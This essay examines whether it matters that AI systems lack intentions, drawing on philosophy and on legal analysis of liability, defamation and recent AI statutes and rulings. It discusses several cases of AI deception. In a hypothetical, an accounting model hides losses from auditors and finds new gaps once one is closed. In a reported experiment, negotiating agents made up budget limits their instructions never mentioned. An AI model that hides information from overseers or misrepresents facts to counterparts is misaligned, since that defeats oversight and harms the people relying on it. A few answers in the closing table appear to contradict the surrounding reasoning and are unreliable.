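In *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, Nardo thinks the dispute over X and Y makes no difference to how dangerous AI is, because anyone can restate the danger in terms of Y. For example, someone might claim that GPT-4 is unsafe because it simulates deceptive people, and a critic might reply that it doesn't simulate anybody and only predicts tokens. Nardo rewrites the claim in the critic's terms, saying that engineers adjusted GPT-4 to predict text from the internet, which contains many conversations in which one character deceives another, so GPT-4 will respond as a deceptive character would. A user who believes the response is misled under either description.

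A system without goals may still be dangerous. But two descriptions of a system justify the same warning only if they lead us to expect the same behaviour, including in unfamiliar situations.

A model doing a firm's accounts might hide a loss from the auditors for different reasons. It may have done so because the emails it was reading resembled a story about fraud, in which case it might behave well when they don't. Or training may have rewarded it for producing good figures, so that it now hides whatever would spoil them. It might then hide losses in situations that no story describes, and if the auditors closed one gap, it might find another. The firm would need different precautions in each case, though both explanations can be given without the word "intends".

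### Systems that want very little

Frankish thinks a chatbot wants only to play the chat game, and that having so few desires is itself a source of risk. People shaped human languages to serve their needs, and he thinks designers devalue language when they reduce it to a game for players that have no needs. They may also distort it. As models write more of the world's text, new models will learn from the output of old ones. We don't know which patterns a model learns to predict text, and some may mean nothing to us. He fears that those patterns could spread over several generations of models until much of what we read is no longer sensitive to human concerns.

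Frankish also expects developers to apply the same methods to education, business, politics and personal relations, which could leave us in a social world that is "smart but heartless". Such systems would be difficult to govern. We can teach people to control themselves partly because they have interests and care what others think. We can't appeal to the interests of a system that has none, so he expects that we will need intrusive control of the people who build and use it.

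Developers can change what a model does by changing what they reward in training, whether or not the model cares about anything, and he may underrate this alternative. He says that if we really want artificial general intelligence, we should begin with social robots that have their own needs and goals, though he is far from sure that we should want it. But such robots would have exactly what the *Reason* reviewer thinks a dangerous system needs.

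### Trusting too much and expecting too little

Someone who believes that a chatbot understands her and wants to help may stop checking what it says. Frankish thinks that users can slip into this belief without noticing, because the chatbot is so good at conversation, and that other people could exploit their trust to manipulate them. This is a reason to avoid saying that chatbots understand, even if some such claims are true.

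"Just predicting" can mislead people in the opposite direction, so that they take too few precautions. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that if models answer questions, give advice and plan trips, we should hold them to the standards for those activities. A hospital manager who thinks a model only finishes sentences might not test its medical advice, even though doctors are acting on it. A firm might leave its passwords where an agent can read them because it assumes a text predictor wouldn't use them.

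Neither Frankish nor Grzankowski and colleagues measure how these ways of talking affect what users do, so it is unclear which mistake is more common. People can make both mistakes about the same system. GPT-4's uneven results with ciphers would have surprised both people who thought it understood ciphers and people who dismissed it as a predictor. For most purposes, it is better to find out how often a system is right in similar cases.

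Some trust depends on intention. If a friend tells us that the ice on a lake is safe, we trust her knowledge of ice, but we also assume that she doesn't want us to drown and would shout if she noticed a crack. A chatbot might correctly tell us how thick the ice should be but not mention that a thaw is due that afternoon. Before relying on it as we rely on a friend, we would want evidence that it gives such warnings without being asked.

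### Why the law asks about intent

Many legal rules depend on what somebody had in mind, but courts often judge this by what the person said and did. Gervais and Nay give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

Criminal law cares more about the actual state of mind, because it is used to decide who deserves punishment. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four levels of fault. Suppose a firm's trading program spreads false rumours to move share prices:

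| Level of fault | What it might mean for the manager who deployed the program |
|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted it to spread rumours. |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that it would, though she wanted only the profits. |
| Recklessness | She knew there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would, and went ahead. |
| Negligence | She didn't realise there was such a risk, but should have. |

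Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain why the law sometimes requires one of the first three. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an honest mistake were enough, fear of being sued would keep people from saying true things about politicians as well as false ones. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* for requiring prosecutors in threat cases to show that the defendant understood how threatening his words were.

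Such rules could leave a loophole if a machine replaces the person. Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software licence in 100 sessions. The agents made up budget limits and cost constraints that their instructions didn't mention. A human negotiator who knowingly did that might face a claim for misrepresentation. If an agent can't know or intend anything, the firm that used it could try to argue that nobody knowingly misrepresented anything.

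### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin want to close the loophole without deciding that machines have minds. They think current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, and propose that the law treat these programs in two of the ways it already treats people and companies.

One is for the law to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. This is broader than Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. On their account, Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance, didn't intend to destroy Alice's car. American tort law, which covers compensation for harm, would treat him as if he had wanted to destroy it, provided he knew the fire was substantially certain to reach it.

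The other is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and ignores what anyone was thinking. The standard would apply to the people who design, train and use the program. They could not lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A company that used AI to manage clients' money, for example, would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser would.

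Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes, and it makes some up. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and they think it is pointless to ask whether it was malicious. A court would ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. The user does have intentions, so if she wrote the prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or not, and published the result, they would regard that as malice.

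Their proposal would still make sense if AI agents did have intentions. Employees have intentions, and the law makes employers pay for much of the harm that employees do at work. So a court could adopt most of the proposal without deciding whether prediction excludes intention.

It is less clear that objective standards leave free speech unharmed. Ayres and Balkin say that a program, unlike a speaker, can't be frightened into silence. But a company that is liable for careless design might train its model to refuse all questions about politicians' crimes, which would withhold true answers as well as false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law generally doesn't protect speech more when it considers listeners as well as speakers. The worry remains, because the usual protection for speakers, which they would weaken here, also keeps true information available to listeners.

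Gervais and Nay think that denying intentions to machines gives too much weight to a question the law can avoid. They would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, while keeping people responsible for it. In practice, the two proposals often lead to the same defendant. Gervais and Nay add that, in criminal law, evidence that agents persist and deceive also bears on what the people who deploy them know. A manager who sincerely believed that her system "just predicts text" might not be reckless, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but she could still be negligent. If she had avoided testing the system so as not to learn of the risk, a court could treat her as having known about it.

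Holding the people behind a machine responsible works only if they can be identified. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, among them corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position.

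### Laws and rulings since 2025

California has adopted a rule close to Ayres and Balkin's in spirit. Under AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026 according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

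Texas took a different approach in a law that came into force on the same day, as IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reports. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. According to Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation*, it isn't enough to show that a system affects a protected group worse than others. If a hiring program rejected far more women than men, though nobody meant it to, that result alone would not prove a breach. The rule concerns the intent of the developer or deployer, so finding that the program itself had aims wouldn't by itself change the outcome.

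Courts have also dealt with chatbot cases without deciding what the chatbot intends. *Garcia v. Character.AI* concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who took his own life after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot. The plaintiff alleged that the defendants had designed a product that encouraged dependence and lacked adequate safeguards. The defendants answered that the chatbot was a neutral tool and its outputs were protected speech. In 2025, before any trial of the facts, the court declined to dismiss the case on those grounds. According to Gervais and Nay, the court focused on the product's design and what its makers could foresee, and the chatbot's lack of consciousness didn't settle the matter.

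### Which questions need an answer about intention

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund, and the customer loses money. Several questions might follow, along with broader ones about the system:

| Question | Does it depend on what the system intends? |
|---|---|
| Could the system do serious harm? | No. It depends on what the system can do and what it has access to. |
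| If the company blocks one harmful route, will the system find another? | Partly. It depends on whether something in the system works like a lasting aim, which researchers can test. |
| Should the next customer rely on it? | Mostly no. Its record on similar questions is a better guide. |
| Did the chatbot lie? | Yes. A lie requires an intention to deceive, and a false answer may be only a mistake. |
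| Does the company owe compensation? | Usually not, if the court applies an objective standard to the company. |
| Did a manager commit a crime? | No, but it may depend on what she intended or knew. |
| Does the chatbot itself deserve blame? | Yes, although an intention wouldn't be enough. |

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. Some of those laws define an offence partly by the offender's state of mind. For example, taking someone's suitcase in order to keep it is theft, but taking it by mistake isn't. To tell whether an agent had complied with such a law, its designers would need to treat something in the agent as intent, even if they doubted that it was real intent.

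Blaming the agent would require more than that. A dog that steals a sausage presumably means to get it, but we don't put the dog on trial, because we think it can't understand why taking the sausage was wrong or see punishment as more than something unpleasant. Gervais and Nay reject criminal punishment for AI systems on similar grounds, because punishment presupposes someone we can meaningfully blame.
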